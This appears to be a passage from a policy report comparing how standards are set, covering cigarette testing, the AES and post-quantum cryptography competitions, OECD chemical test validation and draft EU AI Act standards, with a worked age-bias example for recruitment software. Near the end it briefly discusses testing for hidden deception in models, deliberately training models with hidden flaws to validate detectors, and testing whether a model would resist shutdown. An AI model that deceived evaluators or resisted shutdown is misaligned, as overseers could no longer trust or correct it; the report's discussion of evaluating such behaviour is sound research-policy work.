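The tobacco companies and the NSA each controlled the draft, and few people on the committees were able and willing to challenge it. Allied Tube fits this pattern less well, because the experts on the panel approved the plastic conduit and the steel companies outvoted them at the end. Independent experts on a drafting group have little power if the final vote is open to anyone who pays to attend.

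In the other two cases, too, a product could pass the test without being as safe as people assumed. A ventilated cigarette met the tar limit when a machine smoked it. A product could implement Dual_EC_DRBG perfectly, earn its certificate, and still produce keys that someone could predict. Researchers had published both flaws years before anyone with authority acted on them. The generator was dropped soon after evidence of intent emerged, but Europe still uses the cigarette test despite such evidence because a directive names the method.

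No published document shows a company or government doing anything like this to an AI standard. The nearest case is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which the companies reportedly lost. The lack of documents offers limited reassurance, because the tobacco committee had existed for thirty years before the files came out, and the working papers of SC 42 and JTC 21 are not public.

AI standard-setting has some advantages over tobacco's. By either published count, industry's share of JTC 21 is well below the 80% that the Philip Morris employee claimed for the tobacco committee, and the companies on JTC 21 do not all sell the same product. The AI Act does not prescribe particular test methods, so the Commission can withdraw its citation of a faulty standard without waiting for Parliament to amend the law.

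The April 2026 ruling on free access may also help outsiders, although CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed it as confirming the current approach and not affecting copyright.

AI is harder to check in other ways. RIVM could buy cigarettes in a shop and put them in a different machine, and Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published text and some mathematics. But a researcher who doubts a company's test of its AI model usually needs the company's permission to look inside the model, and the company can change it after the test.

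Philip Morris spent three years getting a method that lowered its readings by 1 mg. An AI developer may not need a sympathetic committee, because under SC 42's draft on statistical robustness tests it can choose the weaker of two well-known attacks and set its own threshold for passing.

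## Which procedures have let independent research decide?

Between 1997 and 2001, NIST chose a new cipher, a method of encrypting data, by publishing its criteria, accepting designs from anywhere in the world and inviting everyone to attack them. This was a better procedure than the one it later used to approve Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Chemical regulators choose their safety tests more slowly, after trials in several laboratories. Open competitions and laboratory trials don't remove self-interest or judgement, but they make it harder to adopt a method that fails when other people try it.

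### How NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard

The old American cipher, DES, had a key so short that in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying possible keys in turn. The US government had offered a replacement called Skipjack in 1993, but kept the algorithm secret and paired it with a system that let government agents with a court order recover keys.

A panel of five experts examined Skipjack and found no significant risk, but this changed few minds, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), an account by the NIST official responsible for the project. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key recovery system. Outsiders could not check Skipjack itself until the government published it in 1998, when it looked strong for its key size.

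NIST ran the search for the new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public.

| Date | Step | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST publishes draft criteria for comment | |
| April 1997 | A public workshop discusses the criteria | |
| September 1997 | NIST calls for designs | |
| June 1998 | Deadline: 21 packages arrive, six of them incomplete | 15 |
| August 1999 | NIST names the finalists | 5 |
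| October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael, by two Belgians | 1 |
| November 2001 | NIST publishes the standard | |

NIST decided before it saw any designs that it would judge them on security, cost and how well they suited different hardware and software. Participants at the April workshop, rather than the government, chose the key sizes. Each team had to submit working code and an analysis of known attacks, and agree to let everyone use its design for free if it won. Few academics came to the April workshop, so NIST held its later meetings alongside cryptography conferences.

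The 15 designs came from ten countries. Cryptographers in the audience at the first conference began proposing attacks on them, and by March 1999 researchers had claimed attacks on five. NIST then asked conference attendees which designs should advance. Rijndael got 77 yes votes and one no, while LOKI97 and FROG each got one yes and 86 noes. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the five most popular designs became the finalists.

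Nobody had found a significant weakness in any finalist, so attacks could not settle the final choice. Serpent had a larger safety margin than Rijndael, but Rijndael ran consistently well on everything from large computers to smart cards. On a panel of the finalists' designers, all four of Rijndael's rivals named it their second choice, provided that it repeated its scrambling step at least 18 times. NIST chose Rijndael but left the number at 10 to 14, depending on the key size, and explained its decision in the *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. The research had eliminated the weak designs, but NIST still had to decide how much speed to give up for extra safety.

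NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, so it relied on cryptographers' interest in fame and publishable results. A later survey report for NIST mentions an estimate that the NSA alone contributed 13 person-years of analysis. Companies were still slow to switch to AES. The private organisations surveyed first adopted it in 2010, on average.

The same survey estimated that benefits were 29 times costs for the 74 organisations that supplied usable figures. Extrapolating to whole industries raised the ratio to almost 2,000. The lower figure is more believable, though it also depends on respondents' guesses about what would have happened without AES.

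### The candidate that fell after five years

NIST used a similar procedure to find replacements for the public-key algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. Public-key algorithms let strangers agree on a secret key or sign a message. *Status Report on the Third Round* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers up to the first selection.

| Date | Candidates |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | 82 submitted, 69 accepted |
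| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 15 |
| July 2022 | 4 selected, 4 more kept for further study |

In August 2024 NIST published standards based on three of the four selected algorithms. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

Some of the most important attacks came late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break one version of Rainbow in a weekend. Rainbow was one of the seven third-round finalists. The best-known failure was SIKE, one of the four candidates NIST kept for further study.

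SIKE used maps between elliptic curves. A user started from a public curve, followed a secret chain of maps to another curve, and published that curve. Finding the chain from the two curves alone appears very hard, even for a quantum computer. But for two people to arrive at the same key, each also had to reveal where their chain sent certain points.

Cryptographers knew that this extra information might help an attacker. Alagic and colleagues noted that it had already weakened some variants of the underlying method, but not SIKE itself. They called SIKE promising but said it needed more study because it was still fairly new.

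Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to break SIKE. Their attack let them check a guess at part of the chain without knowing the rest. In SIKE's smallest version, one user's secret was a series of 137 choices among three options, which gives about 10⁶⁵ possible chains. An attacker who can check each choice separately needs at most 3 × 137 = 411 checks. The real attack was more complicated, but it took about an hour on one processor core.

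The procedure prevented harm because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard. But SIKE had survived almost five years of public review, and its underlying method dated from 2011. Few people specialised in this kind of mathematics, and the attack relied on a theorem from outside cryptography. Years without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that a candidate is secure, unless we also know how many capable people tried to break it.

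### When an AI model joins the reviewers

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature algorithms, mainly ones that do not depend on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. It received 50 submissions and accepted 40, of which 14 reached the second round, according to slides in the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). NIST continued to ask for attacks, and Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, also encouraged cryptographers to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs. In May 2026, NIST announced that nine candidates, including HAWK, had advanced to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

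HAWK's designers withdrew it only weeks later, after Anthropic published a better attack in July that they had known about since June. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest size, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger sizes remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long, which removed much of its appeal.

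This makes expert attack much less work than it was for AES, but someone still has to check the results. Anthropic's model took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### Rechecking a finished standard

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results relevant to the finished standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points is easy with the secret key and very hard without it. Both standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure. This structure keeps the keys short, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

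NIST had considered this risk in 2022. Another candidate, FrodoKEM, used unstructured lattices, and Alagic and colleagues acknowledged that it might remain secure even if someone broke structured ones. NIST dropped it largely because its public key and encrypted message together took up about 20,000 bytes, roughly twelve times as much as the smallest version of the algorithm that became ML-KEM. Some cryptographers remained uneasy about structured lattices. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog argued that no expert would now rely on one simple type of them as the foundation of security.

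Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm whose number of steps grows much more slowly with the size of the structured grid than cryptographers had expected. Suppose that, for a grid of size *n*, one attack takes 2 to the power *n*/4 steps and another takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*. Both take 2⁶⁴ steps at *n* = 256, but doubling *n* raises the first to 2¹²⁸ and the second only to 2⁸¹. The new attack scales roughly like the second, so enlarging the grid adds less protection than people thought.

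The attack is still impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need far less computation and are already well beyond what is feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

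Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reported that the review group is a new panel of 21 experts. Anthropic had given several of them the results two weeks before publication so the group could release its assessment, with cost estimates, on the same day. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

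Within three days, both NIST and a panel of outside experts had rechecked the standards against a new result, and neither saw a reason to withdraw them. This was a fairly easy case, though, because the attack is so far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve soon, and wants NIST to standardise more algorithms based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST had already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM in 2025.

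A harder case followed within days, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it on what to publish and when. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

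NIST's AES team had worried about a similar situation. Smid recalls asking what NIST would do if the NSA reported a classified flaw in a candidate, since NIST might have had to reject the design without giving a public reason. NIST and the NSA discussed the problem without finding a good answer, but it never arose. In 2026 officials were asking organisations to replace older cryptography partly because of flaws that outsiders could not examine. Secrecy may well be right while people still depend on the vulnerable systems, but it suspends the public checking that makes people trust the standards.

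### How a chemical test becomes a guideline

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has test guidelines that tell laboratories how to find out whether a chemical irritates skin, harms fish or causes cancer. Choosing these tests is closer to the problem AI committees face than choosing a product, as cryptography competitions do.

A country or the European Commission usually proposes a new OECD guideline, and national coordinators decide whether to work on it. The method's supporters must then show that it works outside the laboratory that invented it. Other laboratories learn the written procedure and test the same chemicals under code numbers, so nobody knows what answer to expect. The organisers check whether each laboratory can repeat its own results, whether the laboratories agree with one another, and whether the results match what is already known about the chemicals.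 Independent experts review the evidence, and national coordinators comment on drafts. Once the coordinators approve the text by consensus, the OECD adopts it.

One example is the direct peptide reactivity assay, a test for chemicals that cause skin allergies. These chemicals usually bind to proteins in the skin, so a laboratory mixes the test chemical with two short protein fragments and measures how much of each has disappeared after a day. In the standard version, an average loss above 6.38% counts as positive.

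| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Frank Gerberick and colleagues at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble publish the method |
| 2007 | They publish a way to classify chemicals by their results |
| 2013 | The EU's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests recommends the method, after a trial with 24 coded chemicals in three laboratories |
| February 2015 | The OECD adopts it as Test Guideline 442C |
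| June 2021 | The OECD adopts Guideline 497, which combines it with other non-animal methods |

The guideline came eleven years after the first paper, and the OECD agreed rules for combining the method's results with those of other tests six years after that. The three laboratories agreed on only about three-quarters of the 24 chemicals. In a larger comparison with an established mouse test, the method correctly identified 88 of 109 allergens and 37 of 48 harmless chemicals, or 80% overall (125 of 157). Under the guideline, users should therefore not rely on a negative result alone.

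The mouse test is also imperfect, because mice and people do not always react to the same chemicals. But regulators had agreed to accept it, so they could say how often the new method was wrong. Procter & Gamble had an interest in the result, as the tobacco companies did in the cigarette test. But in this case, other laboratories ran the method on coded chemicals and compared the results with evidence of actual harm.

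Countries also save money by agreeing. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, if a laboratory in one participating country follows an OECD guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, the other countries must accept its data. A pesticide maker can test an ingredient once in Japan and use the results in Germany, though each government still decides whether to allow the pesticide. A country that blocks a sound guideline makes its own companies pay for repeated tests. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* puts the savings at about €309 million a year. An earlier OECD estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million after subtracting the costs of taking part.

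### Two ciphers that ISO turned down

ISO's consensus rules can stop a powerful sponsor that will not share its evidence, even though ISO committees run no competitions and usually no laboratory trials. In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with very little computing power. In 2014 the security subcommittee that sits alongside SC 42 in JTC 1 began considering adding them to an international standard. NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers became the project's editors.

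The NSA had not explained publicly why it thought the designs were secure, and outside experts kept asking it to. When it produced a document in 2017, the experts found little new analysis in it.

Much of the argument concerned the safety margin. A cipher repeats a simple scrambling step many times, and the margin is the share of repetitions that the best known attacks cannot reach. The NSA put the margin at 25% or more for every version. The experts pieced together the NSA's own figures and got lower margins for most versions. For the smallest version of Speck, attacks reached 18 of the 22 repetitions, which left a margin of 4/22, or 18%. The NSA replied that its critics had misread the document.

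| Committee-stage ballot | Yes–no | Yes share |
|---|---|---|
| First, closed February 2017 | 15–8 | 65.2% |
| Second, 2017 | 15–7 | 68.2% |
| Third, closed February 2018 | 14–8 | 63.6% |

In the first ballot, the NSA fell one yes vote short of two-thirds, and 26 countries abstained. It passed two-thirds in the second, which the leadership could have treated as consensus. But at the next meeting the editors refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 about the attacks that outsiders later published, or whether it knew of others. The working group concluded that there was still sustained opposition on a substantial issue and held another ballot. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at its meeting voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue, and four abstained.

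The fullest public account of these meetings comes from participants who were critical of the NSA, so it may be one-sided. The NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG had also reduced trust in the agency, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the technical objections from that of its reputation. The experts refused to accept the ciphers on their sponsor's word, although nobody had broken the full versions. The working group stated that the cancellation was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

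The victory was also limited to one committee. In November 2018 ISO published separate standards for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee is responsible for those standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon one for further use in April 2024.

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

The successful procedures share four conditions, and AI safety evaluation meets each of them only in part.

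| Condition | Cryptography | Chemical testing | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of success | An attack that beats the claimed security level | Agreement between laboratories and with reference data | For some abilities, such as breaking into a test network, but not for most unsafe behaviour |
| Motivated outside testers | Cryptographers, who build careers on attacks | Laboratories in validation trials | Many researchers, but developers control much of their access |
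| Public reasons | Reports after each round | Validation and peer-review reports | Some published evaluations, but committees keep their comments private |
| Paid neutral organiser | NIST | The OECD and its members | Government AI institutes, which have not yet run an open contest to choose a standard's safety tests |

Of the things a competition needs, an organiser would be the easiest to find. NIST and its counterparts in other countries have scientists and public funding, and some of these institutes already test models together. NIST invites public comment on its zero drafts, but a competition would go further by putting rival test methods through the same trials. Political instructions could make an institute less neutral, so it would need to publish its criteria before it knew which method, or whose model, would do well.

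Many people in AI evaluation want to find flaws, but they can rarely test the most capable models as freely as the AES reviewers tested ciphers. Those reviewers could download any candidate and attack it without asking permission.

The lack of an agreed measure is harder to fix. A working attack on a cipher is convincing because others can repeat it, and one can be enough to reject a candidate. Getting a chatbot to give dangerous instructions once also demonstrates a failure, but most chatbots fail occasionally, so a standard would have to specify how often is too often, and under how much pressure. A test for hidden deception has a further problem, because nobody knows for certain which commercial models are deceptive.

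AI institutes could adapt the method of using coded chemicals. Researchers can train some models to have a particular hidden flaw, mix them with models that lack it, and send them all unlabelled to several laboratories to test. That would show how often a test finds the flaw, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the laboratories agree. The main doubt is whether deliberate flaws resemble accidental ones, much as toxicologists have to ask whether a mouse reacts like a person.

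The trials would also have to be much faster. A chemical stays the same during an eleven-year validation, but developers now replace their leading AI models within months. A laboratory trial could easily finish after the models it tested had left the market, so it would have to show that the test works on models built after the trial began.

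## What do AI standards require of safety evaluation so far?

A company that follows the main AI standards has to plan tests, run them and keep the results, but it mostly chooses the tests itself and decides what result is good enough. For example, the European draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

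### The documents and their status

| Document | Status | Content | Test method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published 2023 | Requirements and guidance | None | The organisation decides |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Requirements and guidance | None | The provider decides |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Requirements and guidance | Requires a test plan, refers to no outside test method | The provider decides |
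| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Requirements and guidance | Not about testing | Not applicable |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | In development, July 2026 | Requirements and guidance | Not about testing | Not applicable |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | German enquiry closed October 2026 | Requirements | Has a clause on testing for automation bias | Has a clause on limits to residual risk |
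| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5, accuracy and robustness | Separate projects since August 2026 | Requirements and guidance planned for accuracy | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, classification performance | Published 2022, successor in development | Requirements and guidance | Defines metrics and how to measure them | The user decides |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | In development, July 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

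EN 18286 is the only one of these standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The decision's title covers harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems in general, so the Commission can probably add later standards by amending it. The Commission cannot cite the ISO and IEC documents until they become European standards.

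Many AI standards are still in development. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, counted 44 SC 42 standards published and 48 in development as of July. JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35.

### Two standards for running a company

ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, and one of them deals directly with testing. An organisation that adopts this control has to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI system and when it will use each measure. The guidance suggests that an organisation could base its evaluation plan on acceptable error rates, among other things, but it doesn't specify any rates.

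An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it has such procedures and follows them, but doesn't normally repeat the tests. A bank that buys recruitment software from a certified supplier therefore knows that the supplier manages its AI work in an organised way, but knows little about how the software treats applicants. The Commission objected to using this standard for the AI Act for a different reason, related to the standard's aims and its definition of risk.

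EN 18286 changes less for safety evaluation than CEN-CENELEC claimed when it announced the standard with the words "This standard changes everything." The October 2025 draft has clauses on verification and validation, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. But it has no normative references, so a provider could conform to it without using any outside test standard. An informative annex covers how to choose technical specifications.

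The introduction to the draft of EN 18286 describes quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A provider whose system is not accurate enough therefore has a quality problem, even if its paperwork is good. The draft doesn't define "accurate enough", so the provider has to find a definition elsewhere.

The consumer organisation ANEC helped to write the standard. According to CEN-CENELEC, ANEC welcomed it for turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. This is better than relying on a company's unsupported word, though inspectors can verify mostly the process.

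### Measuring and testing

ISO/IEC TS 4213 comes closest to a test method. It covers classification, or sorting cases into categories such as "qualified" and "not qualified". It defines the usual metrics and explains how to compare systems fairly, for example by keeping the test data separate from the training data.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 1,000 of them are qualified. A system shortlists 570 of the qualified applicants and 450 of the other 9,000.

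- Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is (570 + 8,550) / 10,000 = 91.2%.
- Its precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, is 570 / 1,020 = 55.9%.
- Its recall, the share of qualified applicants who get on the shortlist, is 570 / 1,000 = 57%.

A vendor would probably advertise the first figure, but a qualified applicant would care more about the third. Shared definitions ensure that two laboratories mean the same thing by "recall", but TS 4213 doesn't set a minimum for any of these figures.

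SC 42 is turning it into a full standard that will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation, according to Portail Qualité. The new version may be a better fit for software that ranks applicants, which is more like a recommendation system than a yes-or-no classifier.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more broadly. One part covers applying established software-testing standards to AI. Part 7 is about red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 is about judging the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text. Both are closer to what AI safety researchers do than anything in the published standards.

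Red teaming will be hard to standardise because the result depends so much on the team. Two people might find nothing in a day, while ten specialists break the same system within a month. Both teams would satisfy a standard that only required a company to plan the exercise and write a report. A standard could instead specify the hours, skills and access that a team must have.

### Accuracy and robustness come last

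The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness are the parts that depend most on testing, and the standards for them are among the least advanced. JTC 21 originally covered both in one draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a record kept by the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields. Comments on that version of the draft closed on 6 January 2026.

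JTC 21 has since split the work into separate projects for accuracy and robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026 according to DIN. The two standards will almost certainly miss the end of February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. The committee can reuse its earlier text, but an ordinary 12-week enquiry would have to open by 6 December 2026 to close before the request expires, and publication would take more time after that.

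The draft on human oversight is further along and, unusually, has a clause on one specific kind of test. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the clause deals with automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output even when they have reason not to. A provider could test for this by giving recruiters some deliberately wrong scores and counting how often they correct them. This would measure the software and its users together, which an accuracy figure does not do.

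The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sets requirements for recording events that help to analyse hazardous situations or that may show a system has changed substantially. These records matter for evaluation after sale. For example, if recruitment software keeps no record of its scores, nobody can later check whether they got worse.

The drafts do not fit together yet. The risk-management draft has only one normative reference, to a document on logging, transparency and human oversight that JTC 21 has since split into three. The logging draft refers back to the risk-management draft. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how all the standards relate, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative. These problems look easy to fix, but the Commission had already complained in February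 2025 about how the standards related to one another.

### A recruitment company follows the risk-management draft

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU will face its main duties from December 2027. It could follow prEN 18228, which would give it a presumption of conformity on risk management if the Commission eventually cites the final version.

The company first describes what the software is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For example, a recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The company then lists the ways the software could cause harm, such as giving qualified older applicants lower scores. The draft's annex of example hazards is informative, so the company does not have to use it.

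Next the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk and writes a test plan. It tests the software on the 1,000 qualified applicants from the earlier example, 200 of whom are over 50. The software shortlists 480 of the 800 younger applicants (60%) and 90 of the 200 older ones (45%). Whether that is acceptable depends on which criterion the company chose:

| Criterion | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
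| At least 90% of all decisions are correct | 91.2% | Pass |
| The two age groups' rates differ by no more than 20 points | 15 points | Pass |
| The older group's rate is at least 80% of the younger group's | 45 / 60 = 75% | Fail |

All three criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data would get the same answer. The general requirements for criteria may rule out the weakest ones, and an informative annex covers how to set criteria when a system interferes with fundamental rights. But the draft's scope lets the company decide what level is acceptable.

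The company also chooses how many applicants to include in the test. If it had included only 20 older applicants and the software had shortlisted nine, the rate would again be 45%. But the 95% margin of error would be about 22 points either way, so the true rate could easily be the same as the younger group's 60%. With 200 older applicants, the margin is about 7 points, and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance. According to a note in the draft, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", so the analysis is optional unless another clause requires it.

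| Decision | What is fixed | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | Harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights | Which hazards and groups to examine |
| Which uses to consider | The intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Which kinds of misuse are foreseeable |
| What risk is acceptable | The company must have objective criteria | The level |
| How to test | A written test plan with objectives, means and a schedule | Very probably the metric, the data and the sample size |
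| When to set the pass mark | Before testing (a rule in the Act itself) | The pass mark |
| How to reduce a risk | An order of preference among types of measure | The measure |
| What to do after sale | Collect and review information, and act on it | Probably how large a change calls for action |

I say "very probably" about the metric because the draft's clause on testing is only about three pages long, covers every kind of high-risk system and refers to no outside test method, so it could hardly specify a test for recruitment software. Another JTC 21 draft, prEN 18283, might settle some of what the risk-management draft leaves open, since its title refers to "measures and requirements for managing bias".

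The company must also check that its measures work. If it retrains the software to narrow the age gap, the obvious check is to run the test again. But the draft's definition of verification also allows other kinds of evidence, including a review of documents, so a less careful company might not rerun the test.

### Can a company do everything right and still sell a harmful system?

The age example shows how Kris Shrishak's worry about process requirements could come true under prEN 18228. The company identifies the risk, sets a limit of 20 points and tests the software properly. It finds a gap of 15 points and records a pass, even though qualified older applicants keep losing out on jobs.

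The draft is stricter than this criticism implies in one respect. According to one of its notes, checking conformity includes checking that the system's overall residual risk, the risk left after all the measures, is acceptable. A company that finds its system over the limit can't claim to conform just because it completed the steps. But the company sets the limit itself, and the draft has a process for updating the criteria, so an inspector would want to know whether a limit changed after a bad result.

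A provider of recruitment software can assess its own system before selling it, and no independent body has to read the file first. An authority can examine the file afterwards and dispute the presumption of conformity. EU law also bans age discrimination in employment, whatever criteria the provider chose. The written limit could then become useful evidence against the provider, but the software may already have ranked thousands of people.

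The draft's sentence on acceptable risk follows the scope of ISO 14971 almost word for word. Makers of medical devices have used that standard to manage risk since 2000, so defenders of process standards can fairly point out that the approach has a long record in a field where mistakes can kill people.

But ISO 14971 works alongside other safeguards. IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, sets limits, such as a maximum of 10 microamperes leaking into the patient in normal use from parts that touch the heart. Independent bodies also examine the riskier devices before they go on sale. Recruitment software has neither safeguard, so JTC 21 has borrowed the part of the medical system that leaves the most to the manufacturer.

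The Commission may still object. According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Commission officials said in late 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. If they did so, they had already assessed prEN 18228 by May 2026, and the sentence leaving risk levels to providers was still in it. That suggests the Commission finds the sentence acceptable, but the assessment isn't a decision to cite the standard.

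### Do contexts differ too much for common limits?

Defenders of process requirements argue that no single limit could suit every high-risk system. They are right about standards like prEN 18228, which has to cover everything from exam marking to helping run a power grid.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness testing under the AI Act, argues that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. A tester has to know which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. Recruitment software might have to give the same score when an applicant changes the layout of a CV, while a camera in a factory has to cope with dust.

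The paper, however, concludes that differences between contexts are a reason to write more specific standards. It recommends standards in several layers, with detail suited to the context, and criticises the planned standards for not offering a range of technical options that providers could choose from. The Commission's request had recognised the need for such options.

The committee can write requirements for one kind of system when the law singles it out. The drafts on logging and human oversight both have separate sections on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The human oversight draft includes a clause on technical measures to stop the system from releasing an identification that nobody has reviewed. This is a requirement on what the product does, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon.

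A similar section on recruitment is technically possible. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that generally treated a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The third criterion in the age example applies the same ratio to qualified applicants only. People have criticised the rule for decades, partly because it works badly with small numbers of applicants, but it shows that a common limit is possible within one field.

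A halfway option is to specify the metric but not a limit. A New York City law in force since 2023 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it. A European standard would have the same weakness if it let providers decide which groups to compare.

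The argument from context is therefore a strong objection to a single limit for all uses, but not to limits for particular uses. The new project on accuracy doesn't seem to be moving towards such limits. StandICT.eu describes the project's scope as "not specific to any particular sector", and the description doesn't mention the method promised earlier for adapting requirements to particular fields. The final text might still include one.

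### Do fixed tests age too quickly?

The other defence of process requirements is that AI changes faster than standards do. A committee that had required the fast gradient sign method for robustness tests in 2015 would have been requiring a weak attack two years later. Developers can also train a system on a public test set, deliberately or by accident, and then evaluators can learn very little from the score. A requirement to use suitable, current tests doesn't go out of date in this way.

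The process approach also doesn't require anyone to use the best test. Under the risk-management draft, providers must take the state of the art into account, but the draft, like the Commission's request, defines this as generally accepted good practice. A provider can therefore ignore a new attack until most of the field has accepted it. This protects companies from having to respond to every new paper, but it also makes the process approach slower to react to research than its defenders suggest.

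The cybersecurity draft takes a middle course by naming the types of attack that a provider has to deal with, such as tampering with training data or system inputs. CEN-CENELEC says the draft gives "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. A list of attack types should stay current longer than a list of particular attacks. If the criteria in the final version are as firm as CEN-CENELEC's description implies, they will weaken the claim that AI changes too fast for standards to specify anything but process.

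Standards also have an established way to stay current, which is to cite other documents without a date. The latest edition then applies automatically, according to the risk-management draft. A standard could require a provider to use the current version of a test set that a neutral body maintains. The legal difficulty is that the Commission generally wants dated references in harmonised standards, because otherwise the content could change after its officials had assessed it.

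The argument about ageing applies much more to test methods than to limits on outcomes. An attack on a neural network can become obsolete within months, but the four-fifths rule dates from 1978 and applies in the same way to a written exam and a neural network. A limit can age too, if systems improve so much that every product meets it easily, but the committee could then tighten the number without inventing a new test.

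## Can safety tests of the most capable models be standardised yet?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But no formal committee has published a protocol for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would resist being shut down. SC 42's document on red teaming is still in development, and the Commission has asked JTC 21 only for standards on high-risk systems.

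Other groups have written the norms that developers use in the meantime. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, formal standardisation was too slow for these duties, so lawmakers added a voluntary code of practice.

### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice?

In July 2024, the Commission's AI Office invited companies, civil society groups and academics to help draw up the code. It appointed 13 independent experts to write the text (Euronews, 2025). The experts, who included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

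Nobody voted on the drafts, and the European Commission's call for participants set no test of consensus. It made the chairs responsible for "synthesising submissions" and gave participants two weeks after each meeting to comment in writing. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that they could drop suggestions they had already accepted.

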